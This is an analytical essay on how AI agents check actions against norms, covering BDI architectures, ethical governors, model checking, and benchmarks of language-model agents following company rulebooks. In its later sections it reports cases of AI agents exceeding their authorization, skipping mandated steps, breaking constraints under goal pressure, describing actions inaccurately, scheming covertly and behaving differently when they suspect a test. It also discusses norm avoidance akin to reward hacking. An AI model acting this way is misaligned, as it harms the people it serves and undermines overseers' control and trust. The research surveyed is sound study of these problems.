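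The care robot should probably test each goal when it adopts it and each plan before committing to it, then retest the remaining steps whenever a belief mentioned in a rule changes. This takes less work than a full check before every movement, because most sounds in a corridor have nothing to do with consent or danger. The robot also needs a clock, because consent can lapse without any new sound to prompt a recheck. If the occupant agreed to a visit at nine, the belief that she agreed is still true at midnight.

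### Removing, labelling or pricing a forbidden plan

When the check shows that a plan breaks a norm, the agent can discard the plan, mark it, or count the breach against it. Yan and colleagues call enforcement *regimented* if it prevents violations, and *regulated* if agents can violate norms but face consequences.

Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck's 2009 system, Normative AgentSpeak(L), extends the BDI programming language AgentSpeak(L). When a prohibition comes into force, the agent suppresses the plans that contain the forbidden action, and when an obligation comes into force, it adds a plan for fulfilling it. These changes depend on the conditions under which each norm starts and expires. Winikoff and colleagues object that the agent can't decide to violate a norm. But in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues write that an agent may ignore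 a norm when it first receives it. The two descriptions are compatible if the agent chooses once, on receiving the norm, rather than case by case. Meneguzzi and colleagues also find the norms too coarse, because each covers either a very specific instance of a plan or all its instances. For example, a care robot could suppress "go in" for room 4 or for every room, but not for every room where someone is asleep.

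Accounts differ on whether NoA, an architecture by Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman, discards forbidden actions or labels them. Yan and colleagues report that the first version discarded them and an extension labelled them. Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues write in *Norm Refinement* that NoA agents "do not filter out" options inconsistent with their norms. In *Informed Deliberation during Norm-Governed Practical Reasoning* (2006), each candidate action gets a label that links it to the norms concerned, and the agent can then comply or not. So NoA was labelling actions by 2006 at the latest. In the abstract of *NoA* (2003), Kollingbaum and Norman state only that prohibitions "restrict an agent's behaviour", which fits either method.

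The test behind the labels is simple. Let $T_F$ be the set of forbidden actions, $S_F$ the forbidden states and $S_O$ the states that the agent is obliged to achieve. A plan $p$ is consistent with the agent's norms if and only if

$$p\notin T_F,\qquad S_F\cap\text{effects}(p)=\emptyset,\qquad S_O\cap\text{neg\_effects}(p)=\emptyset$$

A plan passes the check if it isn't forbidden, brings about nothing forbidden, and undoes nothing obligatory. An obligation is *strongly consistent* if every plan for fulfilling it passes, *weakly consistent* if at least one does, and *inconsistent* if none does.

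In Kollingbaum and colleagues' example, a research institute has promised a company that it will analyse some data and keep them confidential. A free computing service requires its users to publish their data. A commercial service doesn't, but the institute can't afford it. Neither option passes the check, so the obligation to deliver the analysis is inconsistent. Because the agent labels both options instead of discarding them, it can still ask the company either for permission to disclose the data or for more money.

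A strict permissibility check could use these labels too, as long as the agent can't carry out a labelled plan until someone removes the obstacle. The care robot could then ask the occupant whether it may come in, because the label on "go in" would show that only her consent is missing.

Meneguzzi and colleagues' own architecture, ν-BDI, counts the breach as a cost. They illustrate it with software that helps an emergency team during a flood. Area 1 is at high risk, and the plan is to isolate it, evacuate everyone to another area, and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. Another requires the emergency services to come from nearby, which here means areas 2 to 4. The agent simulates each version of the plan and computes

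$$\text{utility}(p)=\text{base}(p)+f\,w_f-v\,w_v$$

where $f$ and $v$ are the numbers of norms the plan fulfils and violates, and $w_f$ and $w_v$ are the weights of a fulfilment and a violation. In the example, the base utility is zero and both weights are 1.

| Evacuate to | Send help from | Safe destination? | Help from nearby? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| area 2 | area 3 | no | yes | 0 |
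| area 2 | area 4 | no | yes | 0 |
| area 2 | area 5 | no | no | −2 |
| area 3 | area 4 | yes | yes | 2 |
| area 3 | area 5 | yes | no | 0 |
| area 4 | area 5 | yes | no | 0 |

The agent picks the fourth version, the only one that complies with both norms. It needs the simulation because area 2 is safe at the start and becomes unsafe only when the agent isolates area 1. An agent that compared the plan with the prohibitions in force beforehand would find no violation in evacuating people to area 2.

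The scores are less convincing when the best plan is unavailable. Sending people into an unsafe area then scores the same as sending help from slightly too far away, because each plan fulfils one norm and breaks one. Giving each norm its own weight would help, but fulfilling one norm could still offset breaking another.

Meneguzzi and colleagues mention a strict setting in which the base utility and $w_f$ are both zero. A plan then complies exactly when its utility isn't negative, and the agent can drop a plan at its first violation. But every compliant plan scores zero, so the agent can't prefer a useful one. It seems better to discard the violating plans first and rank the rest by their base utility.

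### The train ticket

Winikoff and colleagues give a full calculation for the passenger who needs a ticket. The agent wants to get to work and may walk (if it is close enough), share a ride, drive, or take the train. It prefers faster options and, when speeds are equal, cheaper ones. If it values sustainability, it treats the train as one step faster than it is, which makes the train equal to a car, so it chooses between them on price.

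A shared ride costs 3, driving 2 and a ticket 1. The expected fine for travelling without a ticket is 1.5, which accounts for the chance of not getting caught. Since ticket money supports a public service, the agent multiplies the ticket price by a weight that reflects its attitude toward such spending.

With a weight of 0.5, the ticket counts as $0.5\times1=0.5$, which is less than the expected fine of 1.5, so the agent buys one. With a weight of 2, the ticket counts as 2, so the agent rides without one. The decision switches at a weight of 1.5. An agent with a weight of 1 gives public spending no special credit but still buys a ticket, because it costs less than the expected fine.

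The norm can also change the agent's choice of transport. If driving costs only 0.8, an agent that doesn't know about tickets will take the train because it believes the train is free. An agent that knows the norm and has a weight of 1 will drive, because 0.8 is less than both the 1 for the ticket and the 1.5 for the fine.

Winikoff and colleagues also list "reputation loss" as a consequence of travelling without a ticket, but the preferences in the example compare only speed and cost, so this loss makes no difference.

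### Whether pricing counts as following a rule

Suppose the ticket inspectors go on strike and the expected fine falls to zero. Travelling without a ticket now costs the agent nothing, while a ticket still costs something at any weight above zero, so even the agent with a weight of 0.5 stops buying tickets. It bought them before because of the fine, and it would have behaved the same way if the railway had abolished the rule and charged 1 for travel with a ticket and 1.5 for travel without. An agent that followed the rule would still buy a ticket during the strike.

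The ν-BDI agent does better on this test because its violation weight need not depend on getting caught, so it can comply when nobody is watching. But a large enough benefit can still outweigh the rule. If breaking the bedroom rule has a violation weight of 10 and each basket of laundry is worth 1, the robot will enter the bedroom for eleven baskets but not for nine.

Winikoff and colleagues would reply that norms are useful partly because people can break them. During the Covid lockdowns, people went out to see their families because they felt they had to. Most people would also excuse a driver who broke the speed limit to get someone to hospital, and would not conclude that she ignores speed limits. This is a fair point against rules that nothing can override, but it doesn't justify overriding a rule for just any reason. The driver would speed in an emergency but not to save on parking.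 The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a rule gives people an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. On this view, an agent follows the bedroom rule if the value of the laundry plays no part in its decision about the rule.

A designer can build this in by listing the considerations that may justify a breach, such as danger to life, and giving all others no weight against the rule. The robot can then handle an emergency that the rule doesn't mention, but it won't go through the door for laundry, however much there is.

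Another option is to put the exception into the penalty. In the programming language that Yan and colleagues propose, a sanction can depend on circumstances. In their example, Alice receives a fine if she doesn't fulfil an obligation within three seconds, unless she is in an emergency. Bob then has two seconds to apply the fine, and the system removes him if he fails. An agent that weighs penalties when deciding whether to break a rule would then count a fine against a breach only outside an emergency. This is close to what the rule-writers want, but it still depends on Bob noticing the breach.

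People may also learn from a violation. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents reason about whether to obey, and a separate system monitors them, classifies any disobedience and responds. The system sanctions some disobedience but also records it as a sign that the rules may need reform. It sanctions trolls without letting them influence reform. A care home could use the same distinction to treat a forbidden rescue as a reason to examine the rule and a forbidden laundry trip as a reason to examine the robot. Both violations begin with a robot going through a door, so the robot's record of its purpose would help whoever classifies them.

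### Looking ahead to a forbidden state

To follow a rule that forbids a state, an agent must predict what its actions will do. BDI platforms lack this look-ahead because they treat an action as a command to send out, and the agent perceives the result only later, as a percept. Meneguzzi and colleagues note that most BDI interpreters contain no formal account of what an action does, and that the programmer is presumed to know.

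Winikoff and colleagues' workaround is to forbid the action instead. This works in the train example because boarding is the only way onto the train. But suppose the care robot must not leave a fire exit blocked. It could block the exit by parking there, leaving a laundry basket there, or pushing a trolley that rolls there. The programmer would have to think of every such action and forbid each one near an exit.

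ν-BDI gives every action a list of the beliefs it adds and a list of those it removes. To test a plan, the agent applies these lists in order to a copy of its beliefs and looks for the forbidden state after each step. If "release the trolley on the ramp" adds "the trolley is at the fire exit", the agent finds the violation without anyone having written a rule about trolleys.

Someone still has to list the effects of each action, which Winikoff and colleagues regard as a significant extra burden. The simulation in ν-BDI also stops at the end of the plan, which keeps the computation manageable but leaves out anything that happens later. It assumes that every action succeeds, so if the robot's lift fails once in fifty attempts and drops the occupant, the simulation never includes the fall. A designer could add a second version of "lift" in which the occupant falls, along with a limit on the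 acceptable risk.

### Governors

Some designers put the check in a separate component, a governor, which receives the proposed action and can restrict or block it. The best-known is the ethical governor that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for armed military robots. It sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that decides to use force, and it applies constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no constraint forbids it and at least one requires it. If an obligation is missing from the list, the robot will therefore not fire in the cases that obligation would have covered. Defaulting to inaction is appropriate for a weapon, but not for a robot that may have to help someone who has fallen.

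A governor of this kind needs the robot's beliefs about the target but can do without much of the planner's reasoning, so engineers can attach it to a planner that nobody fully understands. But it can't apply a rule about purposes unless the planner reports its purpose, and then it depends on the report being accurate. In 2021 Rafael Cardoso and colleagues implemented ethical governors in BDI. A governor written this way has its own explicit beliefs and plans, so engineers can inspect its reasoning, and it has an obvious place to store the purpose of the action it is judging.

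Other governors compare the robot's options with each other. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) builds on one whose "consequence engine" predicts the outcome of each option so that the governor can keep the most ethical. The paper uses formal verification to examine the governor's decisions. A proof of this kind can show that the governor chooses correctly among the predicted outcomes. If the engine wrongly predicts that a resident will step aside, the robot may run into her even if the governor chose correctly.

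### Working through every run

Testing a robot shows only what it did in the runs tested. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out in *Verifying autonomous systems* that people often want autonomous systems for places too dangerous for humans, where it is difficult to assess what might happen. Model checking instead uses a program to explore every run possible in a model of the robot and its surroundings. The program either confirms that a stated property holds in every run or produces a run in which it fails.

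Suppose an engineer wants to verify that the care robot never enters without consent unless it believes the occupant is in danger. The robot checks its plan once, before it commits. The model checker might return this run:

1. The robot hears a thud and believes that the occupant is in danger.
2. The check approves "go in", and the robot commits to it.
3. The robot hears the remark about the dictionary and drops the belief.
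4. The robot carries out the next step of its plan and enters.

The engineer adds a second check just before the entry and runs the model checker again. It may now find a run in which the remark arrives after the second check but before the wheels turn. She then combines the check and the command to enter into one step that nothing can interrupt, and the model checker finds no violation. A tester could easily miss the second fault, since it occurs only if the remark arrives within an interval of a few milliseconds.

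The number of runs grows quickly. If beliefs about danger and consent can each be true or false at each of three moments, there are $4^3=64$ sequences to cover. With ten beliefs, there are more than a billion. Model checkers save work by merging runs that reach the same state, but engineers still have to keep the model small. Separate records help with this because the decision to enter depends on a few beliefs and plans, so the model can leave out the sound waves and motor currents.

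In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) apply the method to agents that may have to choose between imperfect options, for example in unmanned vehicles. When its ordinary plans don't cover a situation, their BDI agent ranks plans by an ethical policy. They verify that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

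The care robot could use a similar ranking if its brakes failed on a ramp. Suppose that it can steer towards a nurse, into an empty wheelchair or through an open bedroom door, and that its policy ranks injuring someone as worse than damaging property, and damaging property as worse than entering without consent. It should take the bedroom if it can, then the wheelchair, and the nurse only if there is nothing else. Write $q\prec p$ when plan $q$ is more ethical than plan $p$. The property to verify is

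$$\Box\Big(\text{Do}(p)\rightarrow\neg\exists q\,\big(\text{Bel}(\text{available}(q))\wedge q\prec p\big)\Big)$$

The box means "at every moment of every run", so the property is that the robot never carries out a plan while believing that a more ethical one is available. The model checker covers all seven combinations in which at least one of the three plans is available.

This proof would still hold if the designer had accidentally ranked damaging a wheelchair as worse than injuring a nurse, because the property requires only that the robot respect the order it has. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, ask more broadly what one should try to prove about such systems, given that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. They argue that collecting values from the people affected isn't enough to guarantee that the system is correct. A designer can at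 least add properties that don't mention the ranking, such as that the robot never steers towards a person when it believes it could hit a wheelchair instead. Checking this property would expose the accidental reversal, but it wouldn't help with cases on which reasonable people disagree.

### Forbidden, or believed to be forbidden

The engineer's proof about the bedroom door concerned the robot's beliefs. It established the first of these properties, and most residents would assume that they were getting the second:

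$$\Box\big(\text{enter}\rightarrow\text{Bel}(\text{consent})\vee\text{Bel}(\text{danger})\big)$$

$$\Box\big(\text{enter}\rightarrow\text{consent}\vee\text{danger}\big)$$

Suppose the robot enters 200 times a year without consent because it believes someone is in danger, and it is wrong one time in ten. It satisfies the first property on all 200 occasions and violates the second on 20. No proof about the robot's decisions will prevent those 20 violations, because they come from mistaken beliefs.

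Even when the robot's beliefs are correct, one property can hold without the other. A proof about decisions covers only what the robot tries to do. If it decides to stay in the corridor and its wheels slip on a wet floor, it may end up in the bedroom without having decided to enter. Proving the second property also requires a model that includes every relevant event. If an engineer left out the possibility that the occupant might withdraw her consent, the proof wouldn't cover that case.

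*Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, by Dennis and Slavkovik, surveys work on machine ethics. Once a machine knows what is right, verification can help ensure that it cannot do wrong.

Engineers therefore need to prove that the robot acts correctly on its beliefs and to measure how often those beliefs are wrong, preferably in the building where it will work. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can combine the two by including the measured error rate in the model, giving a result like "at most 25 wrongful entries a year are expected". This is less reassuring than "never", but it describes what happens in the bedroom as well as what the program does. It also holds only while the measured error rate stays accurate, and a new resident who plays the radio all night could change that rate.

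### Making the exception come true

An agent can satisfy even the second property in an unwanted way, by changing the situation until the rule no longer applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies this kind of problem, called *norm avoidance*, and compares it to reward hacking, in which a learning agent collects its reward by a route the designer didn't intend. For example, if the care robot's goal is to get the laundry, it could take away the occupant's walking frame and wait for her to fall. She would then really be in danger, so the robot would be permitted to enter.

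Alcaraz's experiments vary whether the agent or something external defeats the norm, and whether the agent has a fully compliant route to its goal. In some cases the agent also has a second goal that it can reach only by passing through a state that defeats the norm. These cases are hard to judge from behaviour alone, because a robot that removes the frame to repair it makes the same movement as one that removes it to cause a fall. The goal-plan tree should distinguish them, because the removal is part of the plan for repairing the frame in the first robot and part of the plan for collecting laundry in the second.

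His agents learn from rewards, supervised by advisers that use formal arguments to decide whether a norm applies. He tests each part by experiment and leaves formal guarantees to future work, so his results show what the agents did in the test environments but do not prove that any action is impossible for them.

A rule against endangering residents would stop the robot that takes the walking frame, but not one that stands outside the bedroom and asks every two minutes whether it may come in. If the occupant eventually says yes to make it stop, she has consented, so both properties hold. The designer could add that consent counts only if the robot has asked no more than once that evening. This condition is one of the easier ones to verify, since the model checker needs only the robot's own count of its questions.

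## Separate modules compared with end-to-end learned policies

An engineer can prove something about the care robot's check only because the check is a separate part of the program. Many agents in use in 2026 are language models connected to software tools, with no separate check. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of deploying them, in which a company puts its rulebook in the model's context (the text the model works from) and trusts the model to follow it. The rules are explicit, but a single trained network interprets them, pursues the task and picks the next action.

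### The flattening argument

Jahn and colleagues think this arrangement is a mistake. In their view, working out how to reach a goal and working out what one may do are different kinds of reasoning, and a learned policy compresses both into one function:

$$a_t=\pi(b_t)$$

An end-to-end learned policy uses a single function to map $b_t$, everything the agent has stored by time $t$, to $a_t, its next action. The GRACE paper calls this the "flattening problem" and attributes four faults to it. Nobody can find the grounds for a decision (opacity). Norms that exist only implicitly in the function tend to fail in unfamiliar situations (brittleness). People affected by a decision have no particular rule to challenge (a lack of contestability). Engineers have to verify the whole function instead of one part. GRACE, the architecture the paper proposes, works out which types of action are permissible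 in a separate symbolic module.

The formula alone doesn't establish any of this, since it also fits a BDI agent. The important difference is whether $\pi$ has parts that people can inspect. Jahn and colleagues argue for the four claims without experiments, and some are stronger than others.

The claim about opacity is partly right. Nobody can read a reason off a network's weights, but many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and engineers can read that. Separating the modules removes only some of the opacity. In one of Jahn and colleagues' cases, a patient writes that he will hurt himself and asks the therapy assistant not to intervene. The symbolic module permits the assistant either to report the risk or to respect his wish, and the neural part chooses. If the assistant stays silent, the patient's family would want to know why it chose silence over reporting, but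 the log will record only why silence was permissible.

Both designs can be brittle. A learned policy may misapply a norm in a situation unlike its training data, and a symbolic check will apply its rule as written even when the person who wrote it would have wanted something else. The symbolic check's failures are easier to find in advance because people can read the rules and think of cases, whereas they can find the learned policy's failures only by running the agent.

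A rulebook in the model's context gives people something to challenge. If a resident objects to visits at night, the staff can add a sentence to the rulebook. A separate check applies the amended rule to every action that it recognises as covered, whereas a learned policy may not follow it. Contestability therefore depends on how reliably the agent follows its rulebook, which people can measure.

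The claim about verification has the best support. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used the airline tasks from τ²-bench to compare the same language-model agents with and without a separate check. These tasks simulate a customer-service desk whose software carries out any well-formed request, even one the airline's rules forbid, so no error appears when the agent cancels a booking it shouldn't. With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

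Reddy and colleagues added four "gates", short programs that read the proposed change and the current database, then allow or reject the change. One gate tests whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% when they repeated the experiment with new random seeds. With a stronger model, gpt-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they ran this comparison only once and the gain could be close to zero.

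Almost all of the improvement with the cheap model came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it rejected something. Another gate was right in only 5% of its rejections. A separate check can therefore be badly wrong too, but here it was possible to identify the faulty part and fix or remove it. The gates also did little for tasks that the agent couldn't do. On tasks where a gate intervened at least once, the cheap model still failed two times in three.

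### What a learned policy does better

One task in HANDBOOK.md is to schedule three exit interviews at a fictional university. The rules are in a 41-page PDF, but their author has since amended them by email. The departing employees have written to say when they are free, and the calendar already contains 283 events. A language model can at least attempt this task from a short request. For a BDI agent to do it, a programmer would have to turn all of that material into beliefs, plans and norms, which would probably take much longer than booking the interviews by hand.

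The care robot has a similar problem when it interprets a resident's answer through the door. A resident who says "Oh, wonderful, come in, why don't you" may be consenting or may be furious. A check with a fixed vocabulary needs an earlier component to turn her words into "has consented" or "has not consented". A learned policy can use her words, her tone and the fact that this is the robot's third visit, without anyone having listed these as relevant.

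Information can also be lost between modules, as when a perception module rounds a 0.3 chance of a fall down to "she is fine". Engineers who train the whole system together don't have to decide in advance what each part should pass on, and the perception part can learn to focus on the distinctions that affect the final result. But the same training can let a reward for collecting laundry distort the robot's estimate of whether someone has fallen, and it is hard to get the benefit without this risk.

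Models that learn from examples what is permissible have a mixed record. Jahn and colleagues cite Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments and predicted people's judgments accurately but had systematic biases. Developers have since tried training models on the text of the rules as well as on judgments.

### Training on the rules themselves

OpenAI's version of this is deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). It works roughly like this:

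1. Engineers give a model a request together with the relevant part of a written specification. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the specification, and then its answer.
2. A second model, which also has the specification, scores the results, and the engineers keep the good ones.
3. The engineers delete the specification from the requests they kept and train the model on these examples. The model learns to recall the rules and reason about them without having the text in front of it.
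4. They then train the model by reinforcement learning. A judge with access to the specification scores the answers but doesn't see the reasoning, since rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to write whatever looks compliant.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) applied deliberative alignment to covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. They trained OpenAI's o3 model on a short set of principles against such behaviour and tested it in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. This counts against the claim that norms inside a learned policy always fail in new situations.

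However, the trained model wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks it isn't being tested.

The method also doesn't make the norms easier to change, because step 3 deliberately moves the rules from the text into the weights. If the staff of a care home later amend a rule, they must either have the model retrained or put the amendment in its context and again rely on the model to follow it.

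### How well agents follow a rulebook

Early scores for rule-following varied a lot between models. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the benchmark SOPBench, tested agents on 663 tasks in settings such as a bank and a library. An agent passed only if it made the required checks in the right order, took no forbidden action and left the database in the correct state. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, the only ones it attempted.

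Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) reports that leading models now often pass more than 80% of the older τ-bench tasks in airline, retail and telecom. These scores call for some caution, because *J-tau* (2026) reports that the benchmark still contains unsolvable tasks and that its method of combining scores overstates some models' performance.

Sierra's newer banking tasks are much harder. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents while talking with a simulated customer, and the average task draws on about 19 of those documents. In March 2026 the best model passed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, but it passed only 20.6% of the tasks in all four of four attempts. Scores are higher in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run in which Qwen3.8 Max leads.

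HANDBOOK.md has longer rulebooks and covers office work instead of customer service. Each of its 65 tasks has its own version of a company handbook, with different thresholds and people in charge, so an agent can't rely on a rulebook it has seen before.

| Benchmark | Length of the rules | What counts as a pass | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOrca, all fields (2025) | instructions in the prompt | right checks, right order, right database | GPT-4o, 69.1% |
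| Banking, Sierra's run (2026) | 698 documents | right final database | GPT-5.5, 37.4% |
| Banking, Artificial Analysis' run | 698 documents | right final database | Qwen3.8 Max, 51.3% |
| HANDBOOK.md (July 2026) | 20 to 124 pages | every item on the task's list | Claude Fable 5, 36.2% |

None of these figures measures how often agents obey rules. An agent can fail a banking task because it never found the right document. Even when Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents, the best early score was about 40%, so searching was only part of the difficulty. In HANDBOOK.md, 28% of the items test whether the agent avoided something forbidden, and the rest test whether it did what was required. Allowing one missed item per attempt raises Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%, but the missed item is often important, such as an approval or a hold.

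An agent can also pass while breaking a rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined τ²-bench runs with perfect scores and found agents that had skipped a compulsory calculator and done the arithmetic themselves. In one example, the agent correctly wrote that \$248 plus \$259 is \$507, so the final database was also correct and the run lost no points.

### Three ways to get it wrong

The failures that Panavas and colleagues describe are more informative than the scores, because they went wrong at different points.

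In one task, the handbook requires written authorization from either of two named people before anyone starts an involuntary dismissal. A vice-president who is not one of them emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run examined. In one run it searched for the authorization, noted that there was none, and went ahead anyway, even though it had found the right rule and held the right belief.

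In another, a manager has to approve any unresolved item above \$5,000, and the approval for a \$7,500 item comes from the junior analyst who spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the account and wrongly concluded that the analyst was the company's financial controller. Clearing the item was reasonable given that belief, so the mistake was in the belief itself.

In the last example, a pharmacy may not submit a request if the patient's laboratory results are more than six months old. The results were one day too old, and the date was in the file's name. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file, so it never formed a belief about the age of the results, which it needed to apply the rule.

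A separate check could have stopped all three actions with a list of two names, a table of job titles and a comparison of dates. Panavas and colleagues recommend such checks for a company's most important controls. They found that the models treated the handbook as one more source of information, that it influenced them less as the task went on, and that more reasoning didn't reliably help. However, someone has to write the checks, and covering a whole handbook would take a lot of work because the median handbook is 37 pages long.

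Blocking actions also doesn't help with every kind of failure. *MANTRA* (2026) sorted 10,895 failed compliance checks and found that in 76% of them the agent never made a call that the rules required. If the call should have come before another action, a gate can block that action until the agent makes the call. If the call was a duty in its own right, such as telling a nurse about a fall, there is nothing to block, so the gate needs a deadline and a way to prompt the agent.

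*MANTRA* also found that agents' most common forbidden action in the τ²-bench tasks was handing the customer to a human too early. This matters for designers who want an agent to ask whenever it is unsure. A care robot that calls a nurse about every closed door is safe in one sense, but the nurses will soon stop answering its calls.

### Reasoning about "must" and "may"

Some failures might come from reasoning poorly about norms rather than forgetting or ignoring them. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of reasoning with short inferences that need no tools or long documents, such as whether "littering is not permitted" implies "one must not litter". GPT-4o got 84% of 640 such problems right, and 97% after seeing a worked example of each pattern.

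The subject matter affected the answers, although it makes no difference to the logic. Without examples, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72% when they didn't, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". A company's rules can easily disagree with common sense too, but a symbolic check treats those rules like any others.

Some of the marked errors are arguable, though. GPT-4o denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". Ozeki and colleagues count this as a mistake because whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but they acknowledge that the model read "can choose to" as offering an option. Most people would probably read it the same way.

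Standard deontic logic, the usual formal system for obligation and permission, also allows some odd inferences. In this system, for example, "You must tell the truth" implies "You must tell the truth or lie". Ozeki and colleagues mark this inference as invalid, even though the logic allows it, and the models tended to accept it. A designer who replaced the model with a standard prover would get the wrong answer on this inference every time.

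The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Even so, scores of 97% on single inferences and less than 40% on whole office tasks suggest that basic deontic logic isn't the main obstacle. The dismissal case suggests the same, since GPT-5.5 didn't need a subtle inference to determine that it lacked authorization.

### When the goal presses on the rule

If one function handles both the goal and the norms, a stronger push towards the goal may weaken the norms. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 models in scenarios where a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In some scenarios the agent was told to reach the target, and in others it was only rewarded for doing so. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models were at 25% or above. Newer models had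 higher rates than their predecessors in four model families and lower rates in five.

Some models, when asked afterwards, judged their own behaviour unethical. This is probably the best evidence for a separate check, because these models could make the right judgement but didn't use it when choosing an action. Asking the same model for a verdict before it acts, in a separate step that doesn't mention the target, might be enough to prevent some violations. But the model that scored 0% shows that a learned policy can withstand this kind of pressure, at least in these scenarios.

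OpenAI had a similar problem in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed its authorization without checking back. In some tests it also described its actions inaccurately. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The coverage didn't identify them, so it is hard to tell how large the decline was.

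The model had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one of them.

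A separate check would let engineers make the planner more persistent without retraining the component that sets the limits. But a more persistent planner would also be better at finding plans that the check doesn't cover. The scope of a task is also hard to encode. If a user asks an agent to "sort out my travel", someone or something has to decide whether that includes cancelling a dentist's appointment.

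### Looking for beliefs and intentions inside a learned policy

A designer could keep the learned policy and try to recover the three records from it. Beliefs are the most promising. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, giving it only lists of moves. They then trained a probe, a small second network, to predict the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to alter a square, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. The network had therefore stored the position and was using it, which is close to what a belief record does.

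However, the researchers knew what to look for because each of the 64 squares on an Othello board is empty, black or white. An engineer trying to find "the occupant has consented" in a care robot's network would need many recorded situations that people had labelled as consent or not. Those labels would reintroduce the hand-built vocabulary that the learned policy was supposed to avoid.

Goals are harder to find, but they can sometimes be found. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. A developer couldn't repeat such an investigation before every action, but could carry one out before releasing a model.

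For intentions, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that doesn't require looking inside the agent at all. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome was a reason for its choice, and one can find this out by asking what the agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway. Suppose that it chose action $a$ over an alternative $a'$. It intended the outcomes in a set $Y$ if $Y$ is the smallest set for which

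$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[U\mid a',\ Y\text{ as it would be under }a]$$

In words, if the outcomes in $Y$ were guaranteed, the alternative would have been at least as good.

Suppose the robot that enters the bedroom and bruises the occupant with the door values a sleep record at 5 and the effort of entering at −1, and is indifferent to the bruise. Entering is worth $5-1=4$ and staying out is worth 0. If the maker were going to get the record anyway, staying out would be worth 5, which is better than 4, so the robot intended to send the record. If the bruise were going to happen anyway, staying out would still be worth 0, so the robot didn't intend the bruise.

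The definition uses sets because an agent may have two purposes at once. If the robot also values the occupant's safety at 10, entering is worth $10+5-1=14$. Staying out is worth 5 if only the record is guaranteed, 10 if only her safety is guaranteed, and 15 if both are. Only guaranteeing both would change the decision, so the robot intended both. A tester who removed one purpose at a time would not have detected either.

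A learned policy has no list of utilities for the tester to read, so the tester has to observe its behaviour. Ward and colleagues show how to do this for reinforcement-learning agents and language models. The tester makes clear to the agent that the outcome is already guaranteed, then sees whether it still acts. The method resembles switching off the bed sensor to find out why the robot lifts the occupant. It is fairly easy to use on a language model, because the tester can rerun the model with a changed context.

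The test has two limitations for a permissibility check. The tester has to think of the outcome first, and nobody will test for sleep data without suspecting that the robot wants it. The agent must also believe the guarantee, or it will carry on as before and the tester will wrongly conclude that the outcome wasn't one of its reasons.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

One easy way to find out an agent's goal is to ask it or read the reasoning it writes. In a BDI agent, the recorded goal is normally what led the program to select the plan, so the record can hardly be wrong about that. A language model's written reasoning also influences what it outputs next, but other things in the network may too, and the reasoning need not include them.

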